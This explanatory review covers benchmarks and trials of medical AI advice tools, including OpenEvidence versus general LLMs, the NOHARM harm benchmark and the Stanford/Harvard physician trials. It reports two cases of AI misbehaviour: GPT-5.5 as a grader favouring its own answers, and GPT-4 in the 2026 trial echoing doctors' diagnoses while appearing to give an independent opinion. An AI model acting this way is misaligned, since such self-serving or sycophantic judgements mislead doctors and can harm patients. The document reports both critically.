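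The researchers report each system's win margin, the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. On accuracy, for example, physicians preferred OpenEvidence to GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of comparisons, preferred GPT-5.5 in 14.7% and saw no difference in the rest, so OpenEvidence's margin was 30.3 percentage points. The figures below are each system's average margin against the other three systems, as judged by the physicians who saw only the text.

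| Quality | OpenEvidence | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +24.7 | −2.1 | −1.5 | −21.1 |
| Clinical utility | +29.6 | +3.5 | −13.7 | −19.4 |
| Source quality | +38.8 | −2.7 | −14.1 | −22.1 |
| Completeness | +30.9 | +3.1 | −3.8 | −30.2 |
| Verifiability | +26.2 | +0.5 | −8.6 | −18.0 |

The 25-point margin on accuracy reflects which answers physicians preferred, not how often OpenEvidence was right. A physician who finds one answer slightly more accurate may consider both good enough to act on, or neither. Most of the preferences were mild, and when the researchers counted only "much better" as a win, OpenEvidence's margin fell to 9.6 points.

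The margin was largest for source quality, which is strange because these physicians could not see the sources. They had to guess their quality from the text of each answer, for instance from whether it mentioned a specialist society's guideline.

Answer length also influenced the grades. GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons, and when its answer was longer, it was roughly even with its competitors on accuracy. It may therefore have come last more because its answers were short than because they contained errors. Length doesn't explain OpenEvidence's first place, since it led on accuracy by 17.2 points even when its answer was shorter.

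The low response rate is a more serious worry. Physicians who agree to grade AI answers may be unusual, and regular users might recognise OpenEvidence's style and favour it. About half the graders had an OpenEvidence account, and they preferred its answers on accuracy by 33.8 points. But those without an account also preferred them, by 22.6 points, so familiarity can explain only part of the result.

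### Why the results differ

Newer versions of the general models do not explain the reversal. The NYU group tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, while Feng and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but both studies included Gemini 3.1 Pro. It clearly beat OpenEvidence in the NYU study and lost to it in the later one. OpenEvidence may have improved between the two studies, but outsiders can't tell because the company doesn't number its releases.

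The questions better explain the opposite results. NYU's came from doctors who had chosen to ask GPT, and Real-POCQi's came from doctors who had chosen to ask OpenEvidence. In each study, the kind of tool that doctors had originally asked did better. Feng and colleagues think it quite possible that clinicians use the two for different purposes. In *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), Adam Rodman, a physician who studies medical AI, says he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes tricky cases to a general model for a second opinion. A test would favour the tool with the better medical sources if it consisted of lookups, and the model that reasons best if it consisted of tricky cases.

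Oermann offered Palmer the related explanation that NYU's doctors asked GPT short questions, while those in Real-POCQi were far longer. This is less convincing, because Feng and colleagues print a random sample of 20 questions, and each is a single sentence or less, such as "Management of pelvic inflammatory disease".

The source of the questions can't fully explain the opposite results either, because both groups also used HealthBench. In the NYU study, OpenEvidence scored 25 points below GPT-5.2 on it. Feng and colleagues gave their physicians 187 HealthBench questions, and OpenEvidence came first again, by 14.1 points on accuracy. The most obvious difference is that a panel of LLMs graded the NYU answers using a checklist, while Feng's physicians compared the answers directly.

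A checklist can penalise a good answer for trivial reasons. In a LinkedIn post that Kucharski quotes in *Benchmark bickering*, OpenEvidence gave an example in which it scored 20% worse because it did not use a particular email header. LLMs are also unreliable graders. Feng and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude grade the same pairs of answers that the physicians had graded. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers. When the researchers combined the three models' grades, the ranking of the four systems barely correlated with the physicians' ranking.

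The same experiment offers some support for OpenEvidence, because the LLM graders generally agreed with the physicians on which system was best. OpenEvidence recruited the physicians but not the LLMs, so the result probably isn't due only to who answered the survey.

Human graders can also differ in expertise. NYU's twelve physicians marked each answer separately, and there is no sign that anyone matched them to questions in their own fields. Feng and colleagues matched their graders by specialty, which should make them better judges of accuracy, since a cardiologist is more likely than a dermatologist to notice a wrong dose of a heart drug.

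But doctors often ask questions outside their own specialty, as the *JAMA* data on surgeons and anaesthesiologists suggest. A cardiologist may like a dense answer that a surgeon finds hard to follow. That would fit both OpenEvidence's low clarity mark at NYU and its high marks from specialists, although neither research group tested the idea. Feng and colleagues concede that matching by specialty may make the grades for clinical utility less reliable.

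Even the matched physicians often disagreed with each other. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 100 is perfect agreement, their agreement was between 23 and 38 on four of the qualities and only 9 on verifiability. The averages over hundreds of comparisons can still be sound, but one physician's preference is weak evidence of which answer is better.

Citations also affected the grades. Feng and colleagues made the text-only comparison their main one because citations might reveal which system had written an answer. Among the physicians who saw citations, OpenEvidence's margin on verifiability rose from 26.2 to 59.7 points, as expected if its references are better. Its margin on accuracy also rose, from 24.7 to 35.7 points, although adding references does not make the text more accurate.

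That rise may have occurred because the physicians recognised OpenEvidence, because they checked the references and found that they held up, or simply because they trusted an answer more when its references looked good. They had little time to check, since half of all ratings took about two minutes or less, including reading both answers. Chance may also have contributed, as only 49 physicians saw citations.

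Neither group systematically checked whether the cited papers support the answers. One of the NYU study's reviewers complained that it had no comparison of citation quality, and Feng and colleagues recorded only the physicians' impressions. The main reason to choose a specialised tool is that a doctor can trace its advice to a source, and the two studies offer very little evidence on that point.

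### The dispute over the NYU study

Spichak reports that OpenEvidence wrote to *Nature Medicine*'s editors calling for a retraction and a public apology. The company alleged that the paper's authors had not disclosed a conflict of interest. It said they had asked to use its software to power a competing in-house medical AI, and that the paper appeared after the company refused. Oermann replied that his group stood by the results and had disclosed its relevant interests under institutional and journal rules. He declined to say more.

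The public record doesn't settle who is right. If NYU is building its own system, that would be a relevant interest, because the researchers suggest that hospitals develop LLMs on their own data, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*. Such an interest would not show that the grades are wrong, since the physicians who gave them did not know which answers were OpenEvidence's. An interested researcher could more easily influence the choice of questions. OpenEvidence complains that the researchers did not explain how they chose the 100 queries, and they published only a sample. Feng and colleagues released all their questions, answers and ratings, so anyone can check whether their questions were slanted.

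OpenEvidence's other main objection is that general models have seen the public test questions. Daniel Nadler, its chief executive, told Palmer that his company had chosen not to train on them. The objection is reasonable for MedQA and HealthBench but does not apply to the 100 queries. It is also hard to reconcile with the company's own marketing. Kucharski recalls that OpenEvidence had announced the previous summer that it had achieved a perfect score on the US medical licensing examination, which MedQA imitates. He asks whether the company would have dismissed the exam as unrepresentative if its tool had done badly.

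Wolters Kluwer Health, which owns UpToDate, was less combative. It called the sample limited and impossible to reproduce, and said the study lacked a rigorous standard for correct answers. Its chief medical officer, Peter Bonis, added that LLM graders tend to reward "family resemblance". Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved in the study, had a similar doubt about the human graders. She told Spichak that general models write more fluently, which gives them an advantage when physicians rate answers as a whole. Even so, she and Rodman considered the test on real queries the most compelling part of the study.

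The reviewers also criticised how the NYU group submitted its questions. The group typed them by hand into the specialised tools' websites but sent them to the general models through an API, which lets one program query another. A website may shorten answers or add hidden instructions, so the conditions weren't equal. Oermann's group answered that the specialised tools offered no API. OpenEvidence did provide one for Real-POCQi. Nadler says researchers can now get access case by case, if the company can give them notes on how to test the tool properly. This makes testing easier but also gives the company some say over who tests its product and how.

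### What neither study measures

A better answer does not always change a doctor's decision. If a resident plans to treat a patient's pneumonia with the right antibiotic and asks an AI tool to confirm it, an answer that graders would give 3.6 and one they would give 3.2 lead to the same treatment, provided both name that antibiotic. A resident who has the wrong antibiotic in mind might get more help from the lower-graded answer if it puts the correction in the first line. The graders in both studies were not treating patients and had no treatment plans that an answer could change.

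Neither study included doctors working without AI, so even the better-performing tool may not improve on a doctor's unaided decisions. Ghassemi told Spichak that there is not enough evidence to claim that any of these systems improves patients' outcomes. Rodman thinks this standard is too high for OpenEvidence and UpToDate, because nobody expects a reference work to affect outcomes by itself. His argument is more persuasive for a textbook than for a product that its maker advertises for high-stakes decisions and that doctors consult about particular patients.

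Oermann and Nadler both want the next studies to follow what happens to patients. Oermann suggests large studies that track the patients of doctors with and without access to LLMs. Nadler wants to compare deaths, readmissions and malpractice claims across health systems that adopted different tools by chance. Ethan Goh, who runs a research network that tests medical AI, told Palmer that such studies are possible but would have to deal with many confounding factors. A hospital that adopts a tool early may also have younger doctors, newer equipment or healthier patients, any of which could explain a difference in outcomes.

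Average grades are also a poor measure of rare, dangerous mistakes. If one tool gives dangerous advice in 2% of its answers and another in 4%, a 100-question test would find, on average, two such answers from the first and four from the second, and a difference that small often arises by chance. The lack of a significant difference in safety at NYU is therefore only mildly reassuring.

The rankings are already out of date, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all announced newer models since June. Goh's network updated a newer comparison, NOHARM, on 13 July 2026. It counts severe errors, and four specialised tools did better on it than the general models.

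## NOHARM: how often AI advice could seriously harm a patient

NOHARM (Numerous Options Harm Assessment for Risk in Medicine) is a benchmark that counts the errors in AI advice that could harm a patient and rates how serious the harm could be. ARISE, the research network that Ethan Goh runs with colleagues at Stanford and Harvard, first published it in December 2025. In its July 2026 version, the preprint *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports on 20 recent LLMs and four specialised tools. Depending on the system, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. All NOHARM figures in this section come from the July version.

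### From a consultation to a score

The cases began as electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist about a patient and gets advice based on the medical record. The researchers started with 16,399 consultations and kept the 4,356 recent ones with a specialist's reply. Three physicians then picked 149 with enough detail and clinical importance. They changed ages, laboratory values and other incidental details so that nobody could identify the patients. Specialists reviewed each case, and the researchers dropped any that even one specialist rejected. The final set has 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties.

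Specialists also chose ten variants of each case, with changes that should not affect the advice, such as an additional past illness. This brings the total to 1,100 tasks. Unlike examination questions, many of the cases keep the distracting details and gaps found in doctors' real questions.

To build a list of possible actions, the researchers asked eight LLMs for both good and bad recommendations on each case. Merging duplicates left 4,249 actions, or about 42 per case. Three physicians independently rated each action from 1 to 9, giving 12,747 ratings in total. A rating of 7 or higher means that a doctor should take the action, so leaving it out is an error of omission. A rating of 3 or lower means that a doctor should not take it, so recommending it is an error of commission. Actions rated 4 to 6 are debatable.

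The rating also determines how serious an error is. Errors are severe on actions rated 1 or 9, moderate on those rated 2 or 8, and mild on those rated 3 or 7. An error counts as severe only if all three raters agreed that it was. Otherwise it counts as moderate. The raters were fairly consistent, with scores within two points of each other on 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate actions.

One case describes a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma. Five days after a dose of the immunotherapy drug nivolumab, she had a severe reaction in which she turned blue and her blood pressure and heart rate became unstable. She has recovered, her next dose is due in two weeks, and she wants to continue. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended going ahead with a slower infusion and drugs to dampen a reaction, and warning her that the next reaction could be worse. The abridged version of its answer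 in Wu and colleagues' paper does not mention an allergy specialist. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 recommended cancelling the dose, contacting her oncologist, referring her urgently to an allergy specialist and telling her which symptoms should send her to an emergency department. The grader found no errors in that answer.

The real list for this case is long, but three actions with made-up ratings are enough to show how the scoring works:

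| Action | Rating | Weight | Gemini's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the next dose with protective drugs | 1 | 24 | Recommends it (severe error of commission) |
| Refer her urgently to an allergy specialist | 8 | 8 | Leaves it out (moderate error of omission) |
| Warn her about another reaction | 7 | 1 | Recommends it (correct) |

The weights are the ones NOHARM uses for severe, moderate and mild errors. Precision is the weighted share of the answer's recommendations that are appropriate, here 1 out of 25, or 4%. Recall is the weighted share of the appropriate actions that the answer includes, here 1 out of 9, or 11%. The final score, called F1, combines the two and is low if either is low:

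F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Gemini's answer would score about 6% and GPT-5.5's 100%. An answer that cancels the dose and warns the patient but leaves out the allergy specialist would have a precision of 100%, because it recommends nothing wrong. But its recall would be 11%, so it would score 20%.

An LLM picks out the actions in each answer and matches them to the list, and a second LLM reviews the matches. The physicians' ratings determine which actions are good, so neither LLM has to judge that. The automatic grader's agreement with physicians was 80 on the chance-corrected scale from 0 to 100, and the physicians' agreement with each other was 78. Both grading models are Google's, and the researchers also tested Google's models, but agreement was about the same when Anthropic's Claude did the reviewing.

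### How the systems did

The four specialised tools, AMBOSS LiSA, Doximity Ask, Glass Health and OpenEvidence, had the lowest rates of severe errors and, as a group, higher F1 scores than the four best general models. This supports OpenEvidence's side of the dispute with the NYU group, although UpToDate Expert AI, the other specialised tool in the NYU study, was not among the four.

The specialised tools led the general models with every wording of the request, but the size of the lead varied. When the researchers added instructions that encouraged a complete answer, the general models improved and the specialised tools got worse. The makers of the specialised tools have probably already built in similar instructions. A doctor who uses a general model can apparently get some of the benefit of a specialised tool by asking the model to be thorough.

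Wu and colleagues ran the main tests through APIs. They also typed the 100 original cases into several products by hand, and wherever they had both results, the typed one was worse. The two rounds took place weeks apart, so the products may have improved in between. But doctors also type their questions, so the advice they get may be worse than the ranking suggests. The gap between typed and API results may also partly explain the NYU result, since that group typed its questions only for the specialised tools.

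All the systems did worse on the variants of the cases, even though the right advice was the same. For example, a tool might recommend a needed scan for one patient but omit it for another whose record differs only in an old knee operation. Performance dropped less for the specialised tools than for the general models.

Public test questions weakened the MedQA results, but they are less of a problem for NOHARM because only 30% of its cases are public. The researchers deliberately trained one model on the public cases and gave another the answers to them. Both models scored almost perfectly on those cases but not on the private ones. None of the systems being evaluated showed this pattern.

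Several vendors have nevertheless made more of their rank than the data support. On 15 July 2026, Mullie (2026) announced in *Doximity Outranks OpenEvidence, Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study* that Doximity had outranked OpenEvidence and the leading general models. Fortune (2026) also reported that Doximity Ask ranked first. But on 28 July, AMBOSS (2026) claimed first place for its own tool in *Independent benchmark*, with an F1 score of 86.15% and potential for severe harm in 2.9% of cases. Wu and colleagues found no statistically significant differences in severe errors among the four specialised tools, so rank gives a hospital little reason to choose one over another.

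OpenEvidence disputed Doximity's score. Nadler told Fortune that a rigorous study would not let companies ask for "re-tests". The preprint mentions one repeat test, for an unnamed company that had been updating its system. It was among the tests that the researchers typed by hand, and the preprint includes both results. In October Doximity published an almost identical announcement, *Doximity Outranks Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI Safety* (Phull, 2026), in which it claims a win only over the general models and no longer mentions OpenEvidence.

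### The adviser that recommends nothing

A system that makes a severe error in a quarter of cases still does better than one that recommends nothing. Wu and colleagues scored such an imaginary adviser for comparison. It makes only errors of omission, but these could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, more than for any LLM they tested. For the woman with melanoma, for example, no action means that the next infusion goes ahead as planned.

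Advice can therefore be imperfect and still better than no action. Suppose a 70-year-old man is anaemic from a lack of iron. A tool recommends iron tablets and a colonoscopy but leaves out the blood test for coeliac disease, another possible cause. That is an error of omission, but the colonoscopy could find a bowel cancer that would otherwise keep growing.

Still, 37% is an easy figure to beat. The doctors who wrote to Stanford's specialists presumably planned to do something, and most would have managed at least some of the needed steps without help. A system that causes less harm than inaction on average can also cause more harm to a particular patient, for instance by recommending opioids for a simple urinary infection. It is more useful to compare AI with what the doctor would have done without it, which the researchers tested in a separate study with physicians.

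### What the percentages leave out

The percentages describe potential harm, because no patient received the advice. A doctor might have rejected a dangerous recommendation, and a patient who misses a needed test may turn out to be healthy. The worst figure, 24.6%, therefore doesn't mean that a quarter of patients would come to harm. Wu and colleagues warn against treating the scores as rates of real clinical events.

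The cases are also a narrow sample, drawn from one American academic centre and mostly concerning outpatients with puzzling but not urgent problems. Emergency doctors have less time to correct a mistake. Many questions in routine primary care are easier, so the systems might do better there. The raters came from several institutions, but their judgements reflect how large academic hospitals practise. The raters might expect a referral that a rural doctor four hours from the nearest allergy specialist would reasonably avoid.

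Eight LLMs proposed the fixed list of actions, so a useful step that none of them suggested is probably missing. No system loses marks for leaving that step out, and a physician who recommends it gets no credit. If LLMs miss the same steps, the benchmark could make their advice look more complete than it is, especially in comparison with doctors' advice.

The physicians also rated only medical harm to the patient, not cost, yet a tool can avoid omissions by recommending more tests. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study of 200 cases in which the tests and referrals that LLMs recommended cost 3.2 times as much as those physicians recommended. NOHARM partly limits this problem, because inappropriate tests lower precision and the researchers found that answer length barely affected the ranking. But a merely wasteful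 test may fall in the debatable range, where it has little effect on the score.

Adding new cases is slow because at least three physicians have to rate every action. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) proposes having a panel of LLMs judge harm directly instead. This would be much cheaper, but it would reintroduce the bias that Feng and colleagues found in LLM graders.

### Why doctors miss omissions

Nearly all the systems had lower recall than precision, meaning they left out needed actions more often than they recommended wrong ones. Omissions made up an even larger share of the severe errors among the weaker systems. The automatic grader probably overstates the share of omissions somewhat, because it can count an action as missing when the answer only implies it. For example, an answer that says to start warfarin implies regular blood tests even if it doesn't list them. But this is unlikely to account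 for a share of more than 80%.

Omissions are a particular problem when a doctor is supposed to catch the tool's errors. If the tool recommends another dose of nivolumab, the doctor sees the recommendation and may question it. If the tool recommends cancelling the dose and warning the patient but doesn't mention an allergy specialist, every sentence is correct, and every citation may support the sentence it follows. The doctor could open all the sources and still miss the error, because she is checking what the tool wrote.

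A doctor can notice that the AI's plan is missing a step only if she already knows what a complete plan would contain, and outside her own field she often doesn't. If she writes down her own plan before reading the AI's, she may notice steps the AI left out, but this doesn't help with steps missing from both plans.

The doctor can also consult a second model, because models leave out different things. *IatroBench* (2026), a separate benchmark, scores the harm from omissions in medical answers on a scale from 0 to 4. In one scenario about harm reduction (making a risky behaviour less dangerous for someone who is not going to stop), GPT-5.2 got the worst possible score of 4, while four of the five other models got 1. A doctor who read only GPT-5.2's answer would have missed advice that any of those four could have given her.

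Wu and colleagues tested whether software can do this cross-checking automatically. They arranged general models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in three ways. In the first, a model reviewed and revised its own answer. In the second, another model received the case and the first model's answer, then revised that answer. In the third, several models answered independently and another model combined their answers into one plan.

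Such teams generally did better than a single model. Scores were 2.6 percentage points higher when a different model did the review than when the same model did, as expected if a model tends to overlook the same thing twice. Which model wrote the final version mattered even more. A weak model in that role can remove good recommendations that a stronger one made, and the researchers warn that a careless combination can do worse than one good model.

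Cross-checking is promising because it can correct an omission before the doctor sees the answer, and she would be unlikely to notice the omission herself. But it can't supply a step that all the models overlook. The researchers tested it only on the benchmark, so it's unclear whether doctors would act on the more complete plans.

### The study of 101 physicians

To find out what doctors do with such advice, the researchers recruited 101 generalist physicians, mostly from internal, family and emergency medicine. All had finished their training, and about half worked at academic centres. In April 2026 each physician wrote management plans for six NOHARM cases, two in each of three arms:

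- In the conventional arm, they could search the internet and use reference works but not AI tools.
- In the AI-assisted arm, they could chat with GPT-5.4, at that time the best model on the benchmark when the researchers asked for a concise but complete answer.
- In the any-resource arm, they could use whatever they liked, including ChatGPT and OpenEvidence.

Because every physician worked in all three arms, a few unusually good doctors could not skew the comparison. The order of the arms varied between physicians, so practice or tiredness should not favour any one arm. The same automatic grader scored the resulting 606 plans against the same ratings.

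The physicians wrote better plans in both arms that allowed AI than in the conventional arm. The differences were statistically significant, but Wu and colleagues call the gains modest. Even with AI, the physicians scored lower than the leading LLMs did alone.

Of the 101 physicians with access to the GPT-5.4 assistant, 29 seem never to have used it. The other 72 sent it at least one message in each of 222 cases overall. Scores differed more between plans written with and without AI than between the arms. But physicians chose whether to use AI, so the larger gap could also reflect differences in their skill or in the difficulty of the cases. Those who used the assistant sent an average of 1.8 messages per case, and sending more was not associated with a better plan.

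In a press release, OpenEvidence (2026) advertised another finding from this study. Physicians in the any-resource arm used OpenEvidence for 45 of their 202 plans (22.3%), compared with 40 (19.8%) for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and all other outside AI tools combined. The company calls this lead a sign of physicians' trust, and says in the same release that the benchmark results, which no journal had peer reviewed, deserve "a grain of salt". The lead also doesn't show that OpenEvidence was more useful. Wu and colleagues found that only some of the resources in that arm were associated with better plans, and because physicians could use several for one case, it is hard to credit any single one.

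The physicians also often left out the assistant's valuable recommendations. For instance, if GPT-5.4 had recommended referring the woman with melanoma to an allergy specialist, the referral might still be missing from the physician's plan. This is under-reliance, and it can add to the omissions that the AI itself makes.

The researchers did not establish why this happened. Some physicians may have disagreed with the advice, skimmed it, or considered a step too obvious to write down. A busy doctor doesn't usually write "tell the patient to come back if she gets worse", while an LLM almost always does. If the step isn't written down, the grader can count it as an omission, so part of the LLMs' lead over physicians may reflect how fully each writes. The same effect could have inflated the benefit of AI assistance, since a physician who copies the assistant's list gets credit for steps she would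 have taken anyway.

Wu and colleagues then calculated how each physician's plan would have scored with all of the assistant's recommendations added. The combined plans would have scored higher than both the physicians' own plans and the assistant's answers, so the physicians and the assistant had each included useful steps that the other missed.

This estimate is an upper limit, and the study didn't ask any physician to reach it. Accepting all the advice works well on average when most of it is good, as it was here. But in a clinic, a doctor with the same habit would give another dose of nivolumab if the tool recommended it. Like earlier trials of doctors with GPT-4, the study used written cases, so it can't show whether patients would have done better. The researchers also didn't plant errors in the assistant's advice to test whether physicians who accepted more of it could still reject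 the wrong parts.

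## The Stanford and Harvard trials: whether doctors reason better with AI

Before the 101-physician study, researchers from Stanford and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a Harvard teaching hospital, ran three randomised trials of whether GPT-4 helps doctors reason about written cases. In the trial published in 2024, GPT-4 did not measurably improve doctors' diagnoses, although GPT-4 alone scored far higher than the doctors. In the 2025 trial, doctors using GPT-4 made better decisions about tests and treatment. In the 2026 trial, doctors' diagnostic scores rose after the researchers changed how doctors and the software worked together.

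OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4 several times, so the scores are out of date. But in the 101-physician study, doctors using GPT-5.4 still scored lower than the leading LLMs did alone.

### The 2024 trial: diagnosis

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, recruited 50 physicians at the end of 2023. Most worked in internal medicine, and about half were residents. They randomly assigned 25 physicians to use GPT-4, through an ordinary ChatGPT account, alongside their usual resources, such as UpToDate or Google. The other 25 could use any resource except LLMs. Each physician had an hour to complete up to six vignettes.

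The cases describe real patients and come from a 1994 study of older diagnostic programs. Nobody has published them, so GPT-4 could not have memorised the answers. The researchers also replaced terms that give the diagnosis away. For example, "livedo reticularis", which points to a small group of diseases, became a plain description of a lacy purple and red rash.

For each case the physician wrote down three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, the most likely diagnosis and up to three next steps. Two graders, who did not know which group the physician was in, marked the answer out of 19:

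| Part of the answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Three plausible diagnoses | 3 |
| Findings for and against each diagnosis | 12 |
| Final diagnosis | 2 |
| Next steps, such as tests | 2 |

This scheme rewards a full explanation more than a correct conclusion. A physician who names the right disease, orders the right tests and writes nothing else gets only 5 points.

The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between cases and between doctors, the GPT-4 group scored 2 points higher. The 95% confidence interval ran from −4 to 8 points, so GPT-4 may have made the doctors slightly worse or moderately better. The review *Augmentation or erosion* notes that this rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. Doctors with GPT-4 also finished each case a little faster and got the final diagnosis right somewhat more often, but both differences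 could easily be due to chance.

The researchers also gave GPT-4 alone the same six cases, three times each. Its median score was 92%, and they estimate that it scored 16 points higher than the doctors without AI. That estimate is imprecise (the interval runs from 2 to 30) because the model gave only 18 answers.

GPT-4's lead does not establish that it was the better diagnostician. Most of the points are for listing findings, so part of the lead may reflect how fully it writes, as in the 101-physician study. Also, a clinician had already examined the patient, asked the questions and decided what to include in the vignette, which is much of the work of diagnosis.

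### The 2025 trial: decisions about care

Diagnosis often has a single right answer, but decisions about care usually don't. If a scan shows a small lump in the lung of a frail 85-year-old, his doctor can order a biopsy, repeat the scan in three months or leave the lump alone. The best choice depends on his other illnesses and on what he wants.

The second trial, published in *Nature Medicine*, tested decisions of this kind. *Better Together*, a press release from Beth Israel Deaconess (Mitchell, 2025), describes how 92 practising physicians worked through five cases drawn from real patients, one group with GPT-4 and the other with only conventional resources. GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 percentage points (confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2), according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review of LLMs in surgery. In this trial, the doctors with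 GPT-4 did about as well as GPT-4 alone.

They also took about 119 seconds longer per case. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, said it would be valuable to find out whether GPT-4 actually adds to doctors' reasoning or just gets them to slow down and reflect. A trial could test this by asking a third group to spend two more minutes on each case without AI. In practice, two extra minutes on each of 20 patients would add 40 minutes to a doctor's day.

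The evidence on harm is weaker than the evidence on scores. With GPT-4, 3.7% of answers had the potential for mild to moderate harm, compared with 5.3% without it. If the two groups were the same size and everyone finished, each group gave 230 answers, so the difference is about four answers. The potential for severe harm was nearly identical in the two groups. These figures are not enough to support the claim in the press release's subtitle that physicians with chatbots "made safer decisions".

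It is unclear why GPT-4 helped here but not in the 2024 trial. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* lists several possible reasons: the task, the information available, the scoring and how doctors interacted with the model. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 simulation study, mentions that the later trial gave doctors information in sequence. That may have given them more natural points to consult GPT-4. Doctors may also gain more from a list of options when deciding what to do than when making a diagnosis.

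### The 2026 trial: who gives an opinion first

Everett and colleagues suspected that the trouble in the 2024 trial came from how doctors and GPT-4 worked together. They wrote detailed standing instructions telling GPT-4 to analyse the case separately from the doctor and then compare the two analyses. Between December 2024 and January 2025 they tested this system on 70 physicians, using the same six cases and marking scheme as before.

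Chance decided whether a physician gave an opinion before or after the AI. For the 43 physicians who went first, each case had five steps:

1. The physician read the vignette and wrote her answers, using conventional resources but no AI.
2. She pasted the vignette and her answers into the system.
3. The AI gave its own analysis, with five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood and seven next steps.
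4. It then showed where the two analyses agreed and disagreed, and commented on each diagnosis.
5. She could question the AI about any of this, and then either kept or revised her answers.

The other 27 physicians pasted in the vignette at the start and read the AI's analysis before writing their own answers. They could ask for the comparison afterwards.

Physicians scored 85% when the AI assessed the case before they did and 82% when it did so afterward. The AI alone scored between 87% and 90%, depending on the calculation, but did not do significantly better than either group of physicians.

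No group worked without AI throughout, so the researchers used the answers that physicians in the AI-second group wrote before seeing the AI's analysis as the baseline. Those answers scored 75%. Physicians may put less effort into a draft they can revise, but 75% is close to the 74% that doctors without AI scored in 2024, so this probably did not matter much. A bigger problem is that some of the AI-second group's improvement, from 75% to 82%, may have come from looking at the case again rather than from the AI.

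The AI mainly prevented very poor answers, but it did not help every time. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which together are worth four points, physicians in the AI-second group improved their score in 52 of 146 cases and lowered it in 12.

Whether physicians read the AI's advice before or after forming their own view made little difference to their total score. The 3-point gap could be chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, physicians did better when they read the AI's advice first, by 8.9 percentage points (interval 1.1 to 16). Everett and colleagues think doctors find the advice more persuasive when they read it before forming their own view. That would have helped in this trial, because the AI was usually right, but it would lower scores with a less accurate AI.

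The order also changed the AI's own answer. The researchers had told GPT-4 to complete its analysis before considering the physician's, but when the physician went first, it received the case and the physician's answers in the same message. To check whether it had followed the instruction, they took 29 cases from each group and compared the AI's list with diagnoses that physicians had written on their own. The AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had received the physician's answers, and in 3% when it had not received any physician's answers. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

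The researchers had not planned this analysis, and it covers only two of the six vignettes, but 14 cases against 1 is a large difference. This suggests that GPT-4 often repeated the doctor's ideas while appearing to give an independent opinion. LLMs tend to agree with their users, partly because developers train them on ratings from people, who often rate agreement highly.

This matters most when the doctor is wrong. Suppose she thinks a breathless patient has pneumonia, but he has a blood clot in his lung. She tells the AI what she suspects, and it puts pneumonia on its list. She now believes two separate analyses point to pneumonia, but the AI may have listed it only because she suggested it.

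A doctor can avoid the problem fairly easily by writing down her own view first, so that the AI doesn't influence it, and then giving the AI only the case. Once it has answered, she can show it her view and ask for a comparison. Developers could build this in by withholding the doctor's answer from the model until it has given its own, which is more reliable than telling the model to ignore text it has already received.

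The system also left out the comparison in 10% of the AI-second cases, and it sometimes gave different physicians different diagnoses for the same vignette. It told one physician that a patient with a temperature of 99.6 °F (37.6 °C) had a fever. When she pointed out that the vignette didn't mention a fever, it agreed. A doctor can catch that kind of error by looking back at the case, but it is much harder to notice that a plausible diagnosis is wrong.

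Almost all the physicians (96% to 97%) said the AI's recommendations made them more confident in their list of diagnoses. But some of their answers got worse, so increased confidence is a poor sign of whether the advice helped.

### Why GPT-4 did not help in 2024

Researchers have suggested several reasons why doctors using GPT-4 did so much worse than GPT-4 alone. *Augmentation or erosion* points out that the trial tested none of them, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere.

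One possible explanation is that doctors used GPT-4 as a search engine, perhaps typing "causes of kidney failure with a rash" instead of pasting in the whole case and asking for a diagnosis. Goh and colleagues saved the chats, but the only finding they report from them is that every physician whose chat survived had used the model. The best evidence is indirect and comes from the 2026 trial, where physicians had to paste in the whole vignette and their scores rose. Everett and colleagues credit their redesigned system for the rise, because GPT-4 alone scored about the same in both trials.

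That makes a better model an unlikely explanation, but the doctors' use of AI had changed too. In the 2024 trial, 16% of them used ChatGPT every week. In the 2026 trial, 39% used some form of generative AI that often. The redesigned system also differed in several ways, so it is hard to say how much pasting in the whole case contributed.

A second possible reason is that doctors held to their first diagnosis and dismissed suggestions that contradicted it. The better final diagnoses and next steps in the AI-first group fit this idea, since those doctors had no written answer to defend. But the AI also leaned towards the doctor's view when it went second, which would have left it with less to correct and could explain the same results. The doctors in the AI-second group were not especially stubborn either, since all fourteen who asked the AI nothing after its analysis still changed something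 in their answers. Doctors in the 101-physician study often left out good recommendations, which offers the idea some support, though they may have had other reasons.

Doctors may also have lacked training. Goh and colleagues gave them no instruction in how to use GPT-4, but refined their own prompt over several attempts before testing the model alone. Physicians who already used ChatGPT more than once a month gained 5 points from access to it, and the others lost half a point. This difference is consistent with an effect of skill, but the intervals (−7 to 16 and −8 to 7) overlap almost completely, and regular use is not the same as training. Goh and colleagues proposed either teaching doctors to write better prompts or building good prompts into the software. The 2026 trial tested only built-in prompts.

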